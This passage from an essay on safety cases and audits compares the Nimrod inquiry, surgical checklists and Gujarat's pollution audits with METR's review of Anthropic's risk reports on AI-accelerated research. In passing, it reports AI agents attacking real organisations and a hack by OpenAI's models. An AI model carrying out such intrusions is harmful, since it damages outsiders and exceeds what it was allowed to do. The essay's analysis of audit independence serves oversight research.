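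Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of setting out to prove that a system was safe. He wanted them to be short, and he wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to help write them. He also wanted to move the work from industry to the armed services and their regulator, so his advice to do it "in-house" doesn't support letting a manufacturer vouch for its own product.

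An inquiry into one crash can't show how often safety cases fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case prevents an accident. But Sujan (2016) notes that studies have found a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, since the company uses them to argue that its models' risks are low. METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed several. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

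In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

METR then got much closer access when its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because a company whose models improve faster has less time to make each one safe. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted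 free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on a combined index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

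In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

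The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not accept that its July models had crossed the threshold. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove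 that.

METR's numbers also leave open whether AI alone would double the pace of progress. If AI caused 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and 2.4 at the top.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could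 not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Four conditions help explain why some of these checks worked better than others:

| Condition | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario | Gujarat's new system | Nimrod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known link from step to result | Strong for some items, such as antibiotics | Similar items, but unclear how often staff carried them out | Auditors measured the pollution itself | Completing the document did not fix any hazard |
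| Independent checks | Trained data collectors with no clinical duties | Hospitals reported their own compliance | Random assignment, central pay and repeat readings | The adviser did not read the reports |
| Feedback from outcomes | Researchers counted deaths and complications | The ministry's measure counted checklists | Colleges compared reports with real emissions | A burst duct in 2004 did not prompt a proper review |
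| Room for judgement | Teams adapted the list and discussed each patient | Hospitals could write their own list | Little, but the task needed little | Plenty, but people assumed the answer |

Room for judgement seems to help only when the people using it are looking for problems and someone else can challenge their conclusions. It helped the surgical teams but did not protect the Nimrod's crew. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a factory for bad results, but METR has no such regulator behind it.

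### Which conditions AI safety meets

AI safety is weakest on evidence that its steps produce the intended results. Some steps have an obvious purpose, such as disconnecting a hacking test from the internet so that the model can't attack outsiders. But nobody has shown that companies with safety frameworks, or models that pass safety evaluations, cause fewer catastrophes. In their surgical checklist study, Haynes and colleagues aimed for about 500 patients per hospital in each phase to detect a 20% fall in complications. Researchers can't count AI catastrophes in the same way, because the aim is to prevent even one. They could instead study which safeguards reduce more common harms, such as fraud or unauthorised intrusions.

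AI auditors are becoming more independent, but they are still not fully so. METR took no payment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which QinetiQ never did in the Nimrod case. But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and METR depended on the company's cooperation for access. Under the White House accord, companies will choose and hire their own auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The EU's AI Office comes closer to independence because it can run its own evaluations without a company's invitation.

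Feedback comes mainly from incidents short of catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute changed its testing after agents attacked real organisations, and OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. Both responded to a warning better than the people responsible for the Nimrod did. But companies and evaluators found some of these incidents by chance or months later, and California's reporting law did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models.

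AI developers have plenty of room for judgement, but too much of that judgement is left to the company that wants to release the model. METR's assessment shows how an outsider can use judgement well. METR gave a best estimate and explained how wrong it might be, whereas Anthropic publicly reported only that the figure was below two.

Governments could copy parts of the Gujarat system for AI. A regulator could randomly assign evaluators to companies, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team repeat some of their tests without warning. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms took part, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. The second team would also need access to the evidence the company withheld from the public, or it could only check how well the first team had summarised it.
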